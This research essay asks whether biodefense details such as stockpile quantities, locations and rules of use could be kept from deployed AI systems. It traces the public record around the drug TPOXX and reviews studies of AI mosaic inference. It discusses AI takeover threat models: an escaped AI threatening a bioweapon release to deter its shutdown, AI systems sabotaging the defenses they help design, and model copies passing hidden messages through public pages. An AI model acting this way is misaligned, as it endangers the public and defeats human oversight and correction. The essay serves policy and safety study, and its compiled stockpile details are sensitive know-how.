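# Can biodefense capabilities be kept secret from widely deployed AI systems?

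## Why hide biodefenses from AI systems, and what would hiding them mean?

Biodefense is everything meant to prevent, detect, withstand or treat a biological attack or a pandemic. It includes respirators, air cleaning, disease monitoring and medical countermeasures, which are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that governments hold or develop against biological threats. Governments built most of it to protect against natural outbreaks, hostile states and terrorists. Some people who work on catastrophic risk now add a more speculative adversary, a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

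If a widely deployed AI system ever considered a biological attack, its plans would depend partly on what it knew about the defenses it would face. AI systems learn from a large share of the public record, and they are increasingly used inside the agencies and companies that build those defenses. No published study seems to address whether such facts could be kept from them, so most of the evidence has to come from research on related questions, such as how governments keep secrets and how AI models learn.

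### The leverage argument

The researcher Carl Shulman explained the underlying worry at length in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He imagines AI systems that have escaped their developers' control but own hardly any physical resources. They would favor actions that require knowledge over those that require factories. Shulman argues that biological weapons depend less on heavy equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction, while nuclear weapons need uranium mines and centrifuges.

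Suppose the developers then discover the problem and want to destroy the data centers. They might not go ahead if the AI had shown that it could kill most of the population. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a government ought to fight anyway, since giving in would only leave the AI in charge. Shulman answered that officials would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might be true, with no good way to check them. He didn't think this threat alone would be enough for a takeover, but he thought it could deter many of the countermeasures that people would otherwise take.

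All of that bargaining power rests on the weapon working. If most people would survive the attack, the threat buys much less.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie drew that conclusion in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization that runs a podcast. He then ran biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The host, Rob Wiblin, had pointed out that pathogens do not hurt an AI system, and that threatening to release one could help it avoid a shutdown. Snyder-Beattie replied that some response measures could "help with a deterrence by denial strategy" and make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems. This was one remark in a long conversation about protecting people from pandemics, and he offered it as an interesting argument without developing it.

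Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) consider both too weak for biology, where investigators may take a long time to establish who attacked, or may never agree. They propose making societies able to contain an outbreak and recover from it so quickly that adversaries doubt an attack would succeed. This is still a form of denial as defined here. Their argument is mainly about human adversaries, and applying it to AI systems requires further argument.

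Shulman gives part of the argument for that step in his interview. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI system during training, so he suspects that the aims that survive training will put little weight on the survival of any one copy. Threatening to destroy copies in retaliation for an attack might then do little to deter it, as long as some copies and the means to rebuild were safe somewhere. He adds that the means to rebuild would be very demanding technology. But if the threat of punishment has so little effect on AI systems, the main way left to deter them is to lower an attack's odds of success.

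### Would defenses matter against a far more capable AI?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that wiping out humanity would be extremely hard. In the essay's forum discussion, one commenter disagreed, arguing that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would have no use for biological threats or a long war because it would win easily with machines that copy themselves. On that view, stockpiles of masks and vaccines would make no difference. Someone replied that even if AI went from the level of a brilliant human to superintelligence in only six months, that could leave enough time to win a war.

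In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agreed that people might win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. He said the odds would depend heavily on which AI systems the defenders could use. He guessed that at the limits of technology, defense is not at a large disadvantage to offense, though it might require something grotesque, such as everyone living inside the equivalent of a maximum-containment laboratory. He also thought a biological attack within the reach of a few dozen experts could kill most of humanity if nobody stopped it. Greenblatt therefore gives some reason to think defenses would matter, but none to think the existing ones would be enough.

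A different objection concerns who would build the defenses. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, misaligned AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that good defenses could stop such a plan. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, if a trustworthy AI did the preparing in time. But he doubted that any trustworthy AI would be close enough to the lead. Abram Demski commented on the same page that AI systems would be designing the defensive technology in that scenario, and that if some piece of it stood in their way, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

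Tom Davidson thought people could catch this if a company asked human experts for their own list of promising defenses and compared it with the AI's list. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would never agree on what an omission meant. Davidson's check seems worth running, but it only works on defenses that human experts can think of themselves.

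After these objections, the argument still applies to a middle range of AI systems, those capable enough to plan an attack but not so capable that nothing people build makes a difference. The argument is stronger if the system is in a hurry, because a patient one could wait until it had something better than a pathogen. Shulman suggests that some systems might hurry because a newer generation could replace them or someone could discover them while they waited. But a hurried system is also harder to deter if it is willing to gamble, and Snyder-Beattie credits Greenblatt with the suggestion that an AI might gamble on a very risky biological attack. Even where deterrence works, it prevents only biological attacks. Ajeya (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, expects biodefense work to help against misaligned AI as well as human attackers, but calls biological weapons "just one path to AI takeover".

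### Why secrecy is tempting, and why it is awkward

The case for hiding a defense is that details about it help anyone trying to get around it. An attacker who knows where a stockpile is can try to destroy it, and one who knows a defense's weaknesses can plan to exploit them. Kokotajlo had this in mind when he worried that a stronger AI would find a way to sabotage the countermeasures of a weaker, friendlier one.

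A secret defense doesn't deter attacks, because deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. For example, a new defense might cut an attack's chance of success from 60 percent to 10 percent (these numbers are invented). An AI system with information about the defense would have good reason not to attack. A system without it would still estimate a 60 percent chance, go ahead, and most likely fail. The defense would save lives in that attack, but a failed biological attack can still kill a great many people.

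The problem is worse when an AI makes threats. A government with a hidden defense can refuse the AI's demands with more confidence, but the AI doesn't know why its threat no longer works and may carry it out.

One compromise is to show that the defenses are strong but hide the details. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack will succeed, which requires adversaries to see some evidence of the defenses. A secrecy policy therefore has to specify what to hide and what to show. Hiding the details may still be bad policy, because doctors, suppliers and the public need many of them.

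### Four things a government could hide

A government could hide that a defense exists, how much of it there is and where, how well it works, or the rules for using it.

A government could keep some facts about its respirators secret, but not others. Snyder-Beattie brought a reusable mask with a shelf life of about 20 years to his interview with 80,000 Hours and said that it filters out 99 percent of particles, so the mask's existence and performance are already public. A government that bought a large stock could announce the purchase but keep the number of masks and the warehouse addresses secret. Or it could publish the number and withhold the rules for distributing them, such as who gets masks first and what evidence of an outbreak would make officials hand them out.

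These secrets can be lost in different ways. A defense's existence is a single fact, so one leak reveals it permanently. Quantities and locations change, so a leaked inventory goes out of date, although moving a warehouse is harder than changing a quantity. Performance often follows from physics or biology, so an outsider with a sample or a good enough model may be able to work it out without seeing any protected document. Outsiders can't measure rules in this way, but the people who must follow them in an emergency have to know them beforehand.

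They also differ in how much secrecy weakens deterrence. A defense will not deter an attacker who has never heard of it or thinks it is feeble. But an attacker who knows the defense is strong, and doesn't know only the warehouse addresses, has nearly as much reason to hold back as one who knows those too.

### What it means for an AI system to know something

"The AI knows about the stockpile" is ambiguous too, and the ambiguity matters more than it might seem.

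A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Anything the model learns about masks or vaccines in this process is stored in the weights. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they don't contain facts first published after that.

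A company runs many copies of the model at once, and each running copy is called an instance. All instances of a model start with the same weights, so a fact learned in training is available, at least in principle, to every one of them. But if an official gives one instance a confidential report to summarize, the other instances don't receive it. Even the first instance loses the report when its session ends, unless somebody has set up the system to keep notes.

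Many instances can also look things up, which is called retrieval. An instance with a search tool can find a page that went online this morning, even though its weights contain nothing about that page. Only that instance then has the page's contents, but any other instance with the same tool could run the same search.

An AI system runs as many copies, which do not automatically share what each has seen but can do so if they have somewhere to write. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI systems might leave one another information in public web pages, scientific papers or the internal networks where they work, in forms that people would overlook. Training can also spread information, though more slowly. If a developer trains its next model on records of earlier sessions, something that one copy read can end up in the weights of every copy of the new model.

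Facts about a defense can reach an AI system by five routes:

1. Training. The fact was in the text from which the model learned, and every instance carries it.
2. Retrieval. An instance finds the fact on the web or in a database that it has permission to search.
3. Documents handed to it at work. Someone asks for help with a contract or a test report, and the fact comes along with the request. AI systems on classified networks, which hold information that governments restrict by law to cleared people, receive facts this way.
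4. Inference. Nobody supplies the protected fact, and the instance works it out from others. Where each of the others is harmless alone, this is mosaic inference.
5. Unauthorized access. An instance breaks into a system that holds the fact, or obtains it from someone who has. Shulman expects that AI systems with strong hacking skills would collect a good deal of secret information about the people they were bargaining with.

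Blocking one route can leave the others open. A search tool can still find a page that was filtered out of the training data, and an official can still upload a file with the details after the page is taken down. Demski's scenario is the hard case because an AI system needs the details of a defense to help design it.

The AI instance that sees the secret may well be one that means harm. A commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* observed that advanced AI systems would be far more uniform than a human population, since the most powerful system can copy itself. If training left bad aims in the weights, every instance would have them, including the one working at the vaccine company. The secret would then be safe only if that instance could neither act on what it had read nor pass it on.

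## What do public records show about biodefenses, and could governments close them?

Two of the five routes, training and retrieval, draw on the public record. The record on American biodefense is large, mostly because Congress, investors and doctors need it. No single order could close it, because budgets, contracts, drug approvals and other records come under separate laws. A government that wanted to hide a defense from AI systems would have to deal with them one at a time.

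### Budgets

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), buys and stores medical countermeasures for civilians. Every year it justifies its spending to Congress in a public document. In its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), ASPR asks for $3.34 billion for the 2027 budget year. That includes $654 million for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take countermeasures through late development; $725 million for Project BioShield, which funds the final development and first purchases of these products; and $938 million for the Strategic National Stockpile.

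ASPR publishes details as well as totals. It values the stockpile's inventory at $11.9 billion and reports that domestic manufacturers can produce 660 million doses of pandemic influenza antigen, the active part of a vaccine, within six months of receiving a candidate virus. It also reports having 162 million doses of adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens a vaccine's effect, in 2025. It says that it closed three warehouses that year and what kinds of supplies they had held, but not where they were.

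ASPR's five-year plan, *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), lists the stockpile's estimated funding needs by product. For capsules of the smallpox drug TPOXX, the estimate is $30 million in each of 2025 and 2026, then $72.3 million a year through 2029. The plan gives these figures in dollars and omits the number of doses. But it also describes, for each threat, which products ASPR's partners are still developing, so a careful reader can work out which ones do not exist yet.

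Congress requires ASPR to publish this plan "in a manner that does not compromise national security", so the agency can already leave out sensitive information. It also seems able to publish late, since the plan is due every March but ASPR issued this one in July 2026, more than two years after the previous edition.

The Pentagon funds military biodefense through its Chemical and Biological Defense Program. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) list the program in an unclassified volume. Commercial services republish such figures. For example, HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* lists a 2026 request of $272.9 million for prototypes and a further $247.0 million for advanced technology development.

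The Pentagon's budget exhibits are far more detailed. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2022) has 182 pages on a single budget line for late-stage development. The program asked for $312 million for that line in 2023 and expected to spend $144 million in 2027, so outsiders could see its 2027 plan five years ahead.

Governments can keep a budget secret. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies put secret programs in classified annexes, which only cleared members and staff of Congress can read. The Constitution requires a regular public account of federal spending, but in 1974 the Supreme Court dismissed a taxpayer's challenge to the CIA's secret budget because he lacked standing. The health secretary can classify information up to the level of Secret, so HHS could in principle put programs in a classified annex too.

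The obstacle to closing these records is mostly political. ASPR uses the five-year plan to argue that the country needs to spend $66.9 billion on countermeasures in that period, and that funding at the proposed 2026 level would cover only about half of it. An agency would find it much harder to win more money if most of the people it had to persuade could not see what the money was for.

### Contract notices and spending data

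Federal agencies have to announce most large purchases in advance so that other suppliers can compete. If only one company can supply the product, the agency must explain why. In *Smallpox Antiviral*, BARDA named Chimerix as the company it meant to deal with, stated the type of contract, and explained that it wanted a smallpox drug that works by a different mechanism from TPOXX. Anyone who reads the notice can therefore learn something about the government's strategy as well as what it planned to buy.

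Some procurement notices include quantities. HHS's *J&A Procurement of Smallpox (Mpox) Vaccine for the Strategic National Stockpile* covered 11 million doses of JYNNEOS vaccine, estimated at about $992 million, or roughly $90 a dose. That includes the cost of moving some production to other manufacturers.

After an agency signs a contract, the public database USAspending.gov lists the recipient, amount and dates. The Pentagon's contract data appear there only after 90 days, a delay meant to keep adversaries from following military operations as they happen. The delay does little to hide a stockpile, since a drug bought today may still be in a warehouse years later. The Pentagon also announces many of its larger contracts on the day it awards them.

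Agencies may skip the advance notice where it would compromise national security, and classified contracts stay out of the database. To buy vaccines under classified contracts, HHS would need suppliers with secure buildings and staff who hold security clearances, and it has few suppliers to choose from. The smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS comes from a Danish company, so hiding a purchase could also require a foreign government's cooperation. Rival companies could no longer challenge a bad deal, because they wouldn't know about it.

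### Company filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about their important contracts. Many biodefense companies are small and have one main customer, so their accounts can show how much they deliver to the stockpile. For example, SIGA Technologies, which makes TPOXX, reported $53 million of revenue from the oral form and $26 million from the intravenous form in the first nine months of 2025, all from deliveries to the Strategic National Stockpile (SIGA, 2025). These deliveries made up more than 90% of its product sales.

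The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these filings, lets companies black out confidential contract terms that are not material, meaning not important to an investor's decision. It also tells them not to file classified information. But a customer that provides nine-tenths of sales is material by any standard, and if SIGA withheld the customer's name, investors would still see the revenue.

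SIGA can keep its foreign buyers anonymous, but the sales still appear in its financial results. In November, it reported delivering about $13 million of oral TPOXX to two international customers, which it did not name (SIGA, 2026). A government could hide the purchase itself by buying from a company so large that the order would not be noticeable in its total revenue, buying from a company with no public shareholders, or building its own factory. Any of these would narrow the government's choice of products or take years.

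### Trials, approvals and patents

A government can hide how much of a medicine it owns more easily than how well the medicine works, because people have to test it and doctors have to prescribe it. A 2007 law requires sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest stage at ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and generally to post results within a year of collecting the main data. Each registration lists the drug, the planned number of participants, the trial's locations and the outcomes researchers will measure.

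For national security reasons, the health secretary may waive the requirement to post a trial's results, but that would not hide the trial itself. Researchers have to tell volunteers what they are taking and what it might do to them, and hundreds of volunteers are unlikely to keep that secret for long.

Drug approval makes more information public. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a drug's label and, for a new drug, its reviewers' analysis of the evidence, after removing trade secrets, which mostly concern manufacturing. A government could avoid this by stockpiling the drug unapproved, but using it in an emergency would then require special permission, which the FDA has to announce. Doctors would also be reading about the drug for the first time during an outbreak. For equipment, the federal institute that certifies respirators publishes a list of the models that pass.

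Patents are the one area where the government can impose secrecy on people who have never worked for it. An inventor normally gets a temporary monopoly in return for explaining publicly how an invention works, and the patent office publishes most applications after 18 months. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, and the government does not publish what they cover.

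But a secrecy order is useless once the inventor has published a paper, as academic biologists usually want to do, and it cannot stop a foreign team from making the same discovery. It would also remove much of a company's reason to develop the drug. A government laboratory can simply not apply for a patent.

### Audits and information requests

Auditors look for weaknesses, so their reports can be more useful to an attacker than a budget is. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the inspector general of HHS both examine the stockpile. When a report contains sensitive details, they can give the full version to officials and publish a shorter one. They could restrict all their biodefense work this way without much new law. But then only a few people could press for the weaknesses to be fixed, and the mask shortage of 2020 showed that a stockpile's weaknesses can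 go unfixed for years.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Agencies may refuse if the information is classified, is confidential business information, or is protected by another law. One such law bars agencies from releasing the stockpile's storage locations under the Act, or other information about its contents or readiness that could compromise national security. Congress also created an exemption, with an expiry date, for BARDA's technical data on medical defense weaknesses that are not otherwise publicly known.

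These are probably the most useful existing secrecy rules for biodefense, because they cover only locations and weaknesses. They govern only what agencies must hand over on request, so they don't remove anything that a company, a state health department or a scientist has already published. If an agency releases a record and keeps getting requests for it, the Act requires the agency to post it online, where a search tool can find it.

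### Britain and Canada

Britain discloses less. Its ministers have generally declined, on national security grounds, to tell Parliament how much medicine the country holds against a deliberate attack. Its freedom-of-information law lets officials withhold information for the same reason, and sometimes refuse to say whether they hold it. Officials must usually weigh the public interest in disclosure first.

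Yet in December 2024 Britain announced that it had bought more than five million doses of vaccine against H5 influenza. It seems to publicize its stocks for a pandemic to reassure people, while keeping quiet about its stocks for an attack. This is an odd way to deter attacks, because an attacker would need to know about those stocks to be deterred by them.

Canada is closer to the American practice. Public Services and Procurement Canada announced in *ACAN-Smallpox antiviral* that it planned to buy a smallpox drug from a supplier it had already chosen, and it gave other companies until January 16, 2026 to object. In December SIGA (2026) announced a contract with Canada's public health agency worth up to $47 million, with $27 million of firm orders due by the end of February 2028. It had won a separate contract from the defense department in October. So even if the US closed its own contract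 record, American suppliers would keep announcing their sales to its allies.

### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but permits work on defenses against them. It has no inspectors. To reduce suspicion, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they expanded the information they report. A country with a defensive research program is supposed to describe the program's aims and funding and list its main facilities. For each facility, it gives the location, the number of staff, the floor area of the high-containment laboratories and the policy on publishing results.

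Outsiders can learn about laboratories from countries' declarations, but little about stockpiles. The forms have no questions about how well a countermeasure works. Some countries, including the US, publish their declarations online, while others share theirs only with fellow members.

A government could close this record more easily than almost any other. The declarations are a political commitment with no legal penalty for failing to file, and in recent years only a little more than half of the members have filed one. A country could also keep filing its declarations but stop posting them online. That would keep the text away from web crawlers, but well over a hundred other governments would still be entitled to read it.

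### Following one drug through the record

TPOXX (tecovirimat) appears in nearly all of these records. The National Institutes of Health funded part of the early work on the compound, then called ST-246. The NIH lists its grants in a public database, with the researcher, the amount and a summary of the project. SIGA's patents describe the compound and ways of making it.

Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and deliberately infecting people would be unethical, so the FDA accepted evidence of tecovirimat's effectiveness from animals infected with related viruses. Researchers tested the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers. The FDA approved the capsules on that basis in 2018 and published its reasoning. In 2022, it approved an intravenous form for patients who cannot swallow. Researchers have since tested the drug against mpox, a milder relative of smallpox. According to CDC's *Tecovirimat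 (TPOXX) for Treatment of Monkeypox*, two randomized trials found that it was safe but did not make lesions clear up faster. It is uncertain how far these results apply to smallpox.

The purchases are also easy to follow. SIGA's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2019 names two BARDA contracts, from 2011 and 2018. According to Edison Group's *BARDA exercises first option for IV TPOXX*, the 2018 contract covered up to 212,000 courses of the intravenous drug over ten years. SIGA delivered about 20,000 courses in early 2022, and the government could then order the rest in three batches of 64,000, at about $400 a course. For the capsules, Edison Group's *Geographic expansion underway* lists four possible orders of $112.5 million each and a shelf life of seven years. The trade press also covered such orders, as in BioSpace's *SIGA, US Government Ink $113M Procurement Deal for Smallpox, Mpox Drug*.

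Some of this information becomes public before the drug is delivered. In May 2026 SIGA (2026) told investors it planned to deliver about $26 million of intravenous TPOXX to the stockpile by the end of September. In November SIGA confirmed that it had done so, that this was the last order under the 2018 contract, and that it was still working toward a new contract. More than a year earlier, in *Tecovirimat* (2025), HHS had announced that it intended to buy both forms of the drug from SIGA alone.

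A patient reader of all this ends up with the following:

| | In the public record | Still hidden or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The contract's ceiling for the intravenous form and the size of each order | How many usable courses the stockpile holds today |
| Price | About $400 for an intravenous course, and the value of each order for capsules | Any terms that SIGA blacked out |
| Delivery | The planned quarter, then confirmation afterwards | Shipping days and routes |
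| Location | That the drug is in the national stockpile | The warehouses |
| Performance | Animal results, safety in volunteers and the mpox trials | How well it would treat smallpox in people, which nobody knows |
| Rules for use | The label, and CDC's conditions for giving it to mpox patients | The detailed plan for sharing it out in a smallpox attack |

The gap in the quantity row is narrower than it looks. Edison Group's *Business strength intact, timing risk overdone* used one year's deliveries and the drug's shelf life to estimate how many courses would expire and when. SIGA's investors wanted to know when the government would have to buy more, and an attacker could be interested in the same date. The estimate could still be wrong, because the government tests aging stock and sometimes extends its expiry date, according to ASPR's budget request. An outsider who relies on the official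 shelf life may assume that drugs have expired when they still work.

The rules for using the stockpile are not very secret either, even those the public cannot read. ASPR shares stockpile guidance with state, local and tribal officials through a restricted website, which had 1,158 registered users by December 2025. Any of them could paste a page into an AI system to get a summary.

### What closing the record could not do

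Even if a government closed all of these records, the old documents would still be in circulation. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, holds HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund*, the department's budget request for health emergencies in 2024. The Pentagon exhibit from 2022 is on a private website. SamSearch, a company that copies federal notices, still displays the 2025 notice about tecovirimat after its closing date, under the heading "AI Summary", so at least one AI system has evidently read it already.

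Federal documents are easy to collect and mostly free of copyright, so today's models have very likely been trained on many of these records. A model may not recall every figure correctly, but it can look them up if it has a search tool. The Internet Archive might agree to take down a page, but nobody could find all the private copies or remove the facts from models that people have already downloaded.

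Under the executive order on classified information that President Obama signed in 2009, a US agency that has declassified and released information can classify it again only under strict conditions, including that the agency can reasonably recover it. That condition made sense for a few paper files in a reading room, but it is nearly impossible to meet for a document that has been on the web for a year.

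The same order permits classification by compilation, which means officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that itself qualifies for protection. A complete table of every countermeasure, with its quantity, expiry date and location, could be secret even if each entry had appeared somewhere before. This works well against leaks of the government's own table, but it does not stop an outsider from building a similar one from the separate facts. This is called mosaic inference, and AI systems make the collecting easy.

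Closing the record would protect future information better than information already published. Nobody can learn from the 2024 budget what the stockpile will hold in 2030. If HHS stopped publishing quantities and delivery dates now, outside estimates would get worse every year as old stock expired and new stock arrived. The existence of TPOXX and its trial results would stay public.

If a government hides too much, other countries may also mistake its defenses for a weapons program. To test a vaccine, scientists may need to grow the pathogen and expose animals to it, and people developing a weapon would do some of the same things. Whether the Biological Weapons Convention allows such work depends largely on its purpose, which outsiders cannot see. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the US had run secret defensive projects without declaring them, and arms-control specialists disagreed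 over whether the treaty allowed them.

Some defenses don't carry this risk. A foreign intelligence service that discovered a hidden warehouse of respirators would have little reason for alarm. It would have more reason if it found a hidden laboratory that handled dangerous pathogens, or a secret campaign to vaccinate soldiers, which might look like preparation for an attack. The Convention's forms allow a government to declare the laboratory without disclosing its results, but every other member then has a record of the laboratory's existence, location and staff numbers.

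## Can AI systems work out what is withheld from what is published?

Edison Group's analysts did mosaic inference when they used ordinary financial analysis to estimate how much of the stockpile's TPOXX would expire and when. AI systems can do the same kind of work much faster and more cheaply. We don't know how accurate they would be on biodefense, because all the evidence comes from other subjects.

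### An old argument for secrecy

Intelligence services have long collected harmless scraps of information and fitted them together. American officials turned this practice into a legal argument, the mosaic theory. Under it, an agency can refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for a document that looks harmless, on the grounds that a foreign intelligence service could combine it with others. In an influential 2005 analysis in the *Yale Law Journal*, quoted by the legal site Just Security, David Pozen explained that facts of little use alone "can take on added significance where combined with other items of information". Officials also use the theory to classify documents, and they have relied on it more often in disclosure cases since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

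Pozen, who was still a law student, argued that the mosaic theory is especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. Almost any fact might matter in combination with another, and a judge who doesn't know the other fact can hardly say otherwise. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) accepts the theory as a description of how information works, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. AI makes the description more accurate, but also gives officials a better excuse for withholding whatever they like.

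*Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a case in which the theory was right. In 1987 William Cockell sent a classified message to Colin Powell, then at the White House. The government later released the message twice and blacked out different passages each time. One version mentioned talks about Egypt's military debt. The other removed references to Egypt but kept a question about whether the American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A newspaper had already reported in 1984 that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered American ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. A reader with both versions and the newspaper report can see that the message was about offering Egypt debt relief to get nuclear ships through the canal, which either version alone hides fairly well.

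### An experiment with 4,000 pretend secrets

Rollings and Oard want to help reviewers decide what a government can safely release. A reviewer can quite easily compare two versions of one message, but can't compare a new document with everything already public. Rollings and Oard therefore tested whether software could find the dangerous sentences.

The secrets came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that other researchers had written from Wikipedia so that most answers require facts from two articles. In one of the paper's examples, a system might read that Jack Lemmon was the lead actor in *The Apartment* and that the film won the award for best lead actor, and work out that he won a Best Actor award.

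Rollings and Oard treated the answers to 4,000 questions as secrets. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed for the answer. One of those two represented a document that an official was considering releasing. The other nine represented information already public, which nobody could take back.

Four AI systems then tried to answer the questions. Two were large language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and two were smaller systems built for this kind of question. Whenever a system answered correctly, Rollings and Oard deleted one sentence from the document under review and asked again. They repeated this for every sentence in the document, which usually had about four. If the system got the answer wrong after a deletion, that deletion would have protected the secret.

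Beam Retriever, one of the two specialized systems, was the strongest, answering 2,722 of the 4,000 questions. Deleting one sentence would have prevented 639 of those answers, but no single deletion would have prevented the other 2,083. GPT-4o, with the instructions that got it the most correct answers, answered 2,370 questions, and no single deletion would have prevented 1,380 of those answers.

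Rollings and Oard give three possible reasons for these failures. The system may have learned the answer in training, the document may contain the crucial fact more than once, or the nine public paragraphs may be enough to reveal it. Deleting more sentences would help only if the document repeats the fact. In the other two cases, the secret would be out even if the official withheld the whole document.

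Trying every deletion is practical for a four-sentence paragraph but not for a long report, so Rollings and Oard also checked whether language models could pick the right sentence to delete. GPT-4o picked an effective deletion in 530 of the 990 cases where one existed (54%), which they describe as "no better than random". When the models could suggest two sentences, Llama 3 did slightly better than chance at 62% and GPT-4o fell to 49%. Beam Retriever picked well in 94% of cases, but only when the deletion was meant to stop Beam Retriever itself.

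A censor can't know which AI system an adversary will use. Deleting the sentences whose removal stopped GPT-4o also stopped Beam Retriever in only 285 of the 639 cases where a deletion could have stopped it, and deletions chosen for other systems did no better. An agency that tests its documents against one model could therefore fail to stop another in more than half the cases where a deletion would have worked.

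Rollings and Oard ran a second experiment on a database that stores facts as links, for example between an actor and an award. Here a system counted a secret as fully exposed if it ranked the true link above 100 false ones, many of them absurd, which is easier than producing an answer. They chose 150 links as secrets:

| Result | Secrets |
|---|---|
| Every system could infer the secret from public links alone | 21 |
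| No system could infer it, even with the links under review | 46 |
| No single deletion could prevent the inference | 35 |
| A single deletion helped against at least one system | 48 |

Nearly a third of the secrets were safe without any censorship. When the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people and things, single deletions helped with 72 of the 150 secrets. Real biodefense secrets probably cluster too, since many concern the same few products and suppliers. Careful editing might therefore work somewhat better for them than for random facts.

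The task in these experiments was much easier than investigating a stockpile would be. Rollings and Oard gave each system the right question and ten paragraphs that were known to contain the answer. An AI system investigating a stockpile would have to find the relevant pages among millions, and there might be no answer to find. The language models were also trained on a lot of Wikipedia text, so some of their correct answers came from memory rather than inference.

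Other limits, though, would lead the study to understate what AI systems can work out. Its language models date from 2024 and are much weaker than those of 2026, and a real investigator could use far more than ten paragraphs. On the other hand, a careful official could delete more than one sentence. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to biodefense. But the deletions failed mainly because an official who edits a new document can't edit the old ones, and that would be true in biodefense too.

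### What AI agents can piece together about people

More recent studies have tested agents, AI systems that can plan a task and use tools such as web search. The agents had to find their own evidence by searching the open web for facts about people.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the person. The agent correctly named 226 (67%), gave a wrong name for 25, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while the researchers estimate that a dedicated human investigator might need hours.

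These users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most. For a harder test, the researchers used partly redacted interviews with scientists about using AI in their work, which the AI company Anthropic had published. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists and appeared to be right about nine. The researchers had no answer key for this test, so they judged the matches themselves.

They also built a system that compares large sets of profiles. It found 45.1% of the true matches between Hacker News accounts and LinkedIn profiles, at a threshold strict enough that 99% of the matches it made were correct. An older method found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from a step in which a language model reasoned about a short list of candidates, and without that step the system found 4.4%. It found only 2.8% at the same threshold when linking accounts across different film forums on Reddit,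 because people's posts are much less distinctive when they are just talking about films.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent little more than a person's name and employer. Within ten minutes and for less than $3, it built a profile in which over 90% of the facts were accurate. The researchers distinguish facts that a page states openly, facts that one source implies, and facts that exist in no single source, which they call "Aggregated Mosaic Information". In one of their examples, a student posts a conference's acceptance email for their first paper, with the details masked. Another post praises the food near campus, and the website displays the student's city. If the city has only one university, an agent can identify it and then find the student's name in the conference's list of accepted papers.

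Lermen and colleagues argue that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognize, and that the main change is the cost. Pseudonymous users had been safe because hardly anyone would spend hours identifying them. Much of the record on biodefense has been protected in the same way, because comparing a 182-page budget exhibit with company filings and trial registrations takes a determined reader and usually yields only one uninteresting number. At $4 a question, though, someone could ask a thousand of them for $4,000.

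Each Hacker News user was a real person with a LinkedIn profile for the agent to find, but a secret stockpile might not exist. Lermen and colleagues point out that when a true match is unlikely to be among the candidates, any guess is probably wrong. Agents should do better on biodefense questions that have a short list of possible answers, such as which company could have made a particular vaccine, than on open-ended questions about what a government might be hiding.

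Developers can train models to refuse to investigate people, and could do the same for questions about stockpiles. In the interview experiment, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a refusal or no guess. Such training might stop a human attacker using an ordinary AI product, but it would do little about a misaligned AI, because the model itself has to refuse.

### Mapping military programs from procurement notices

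Researchers have already used AI to study a military that doesn't want them to. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 requests for bids on AI-related projects that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 (*China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026). They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then used a language model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the original Chinese.

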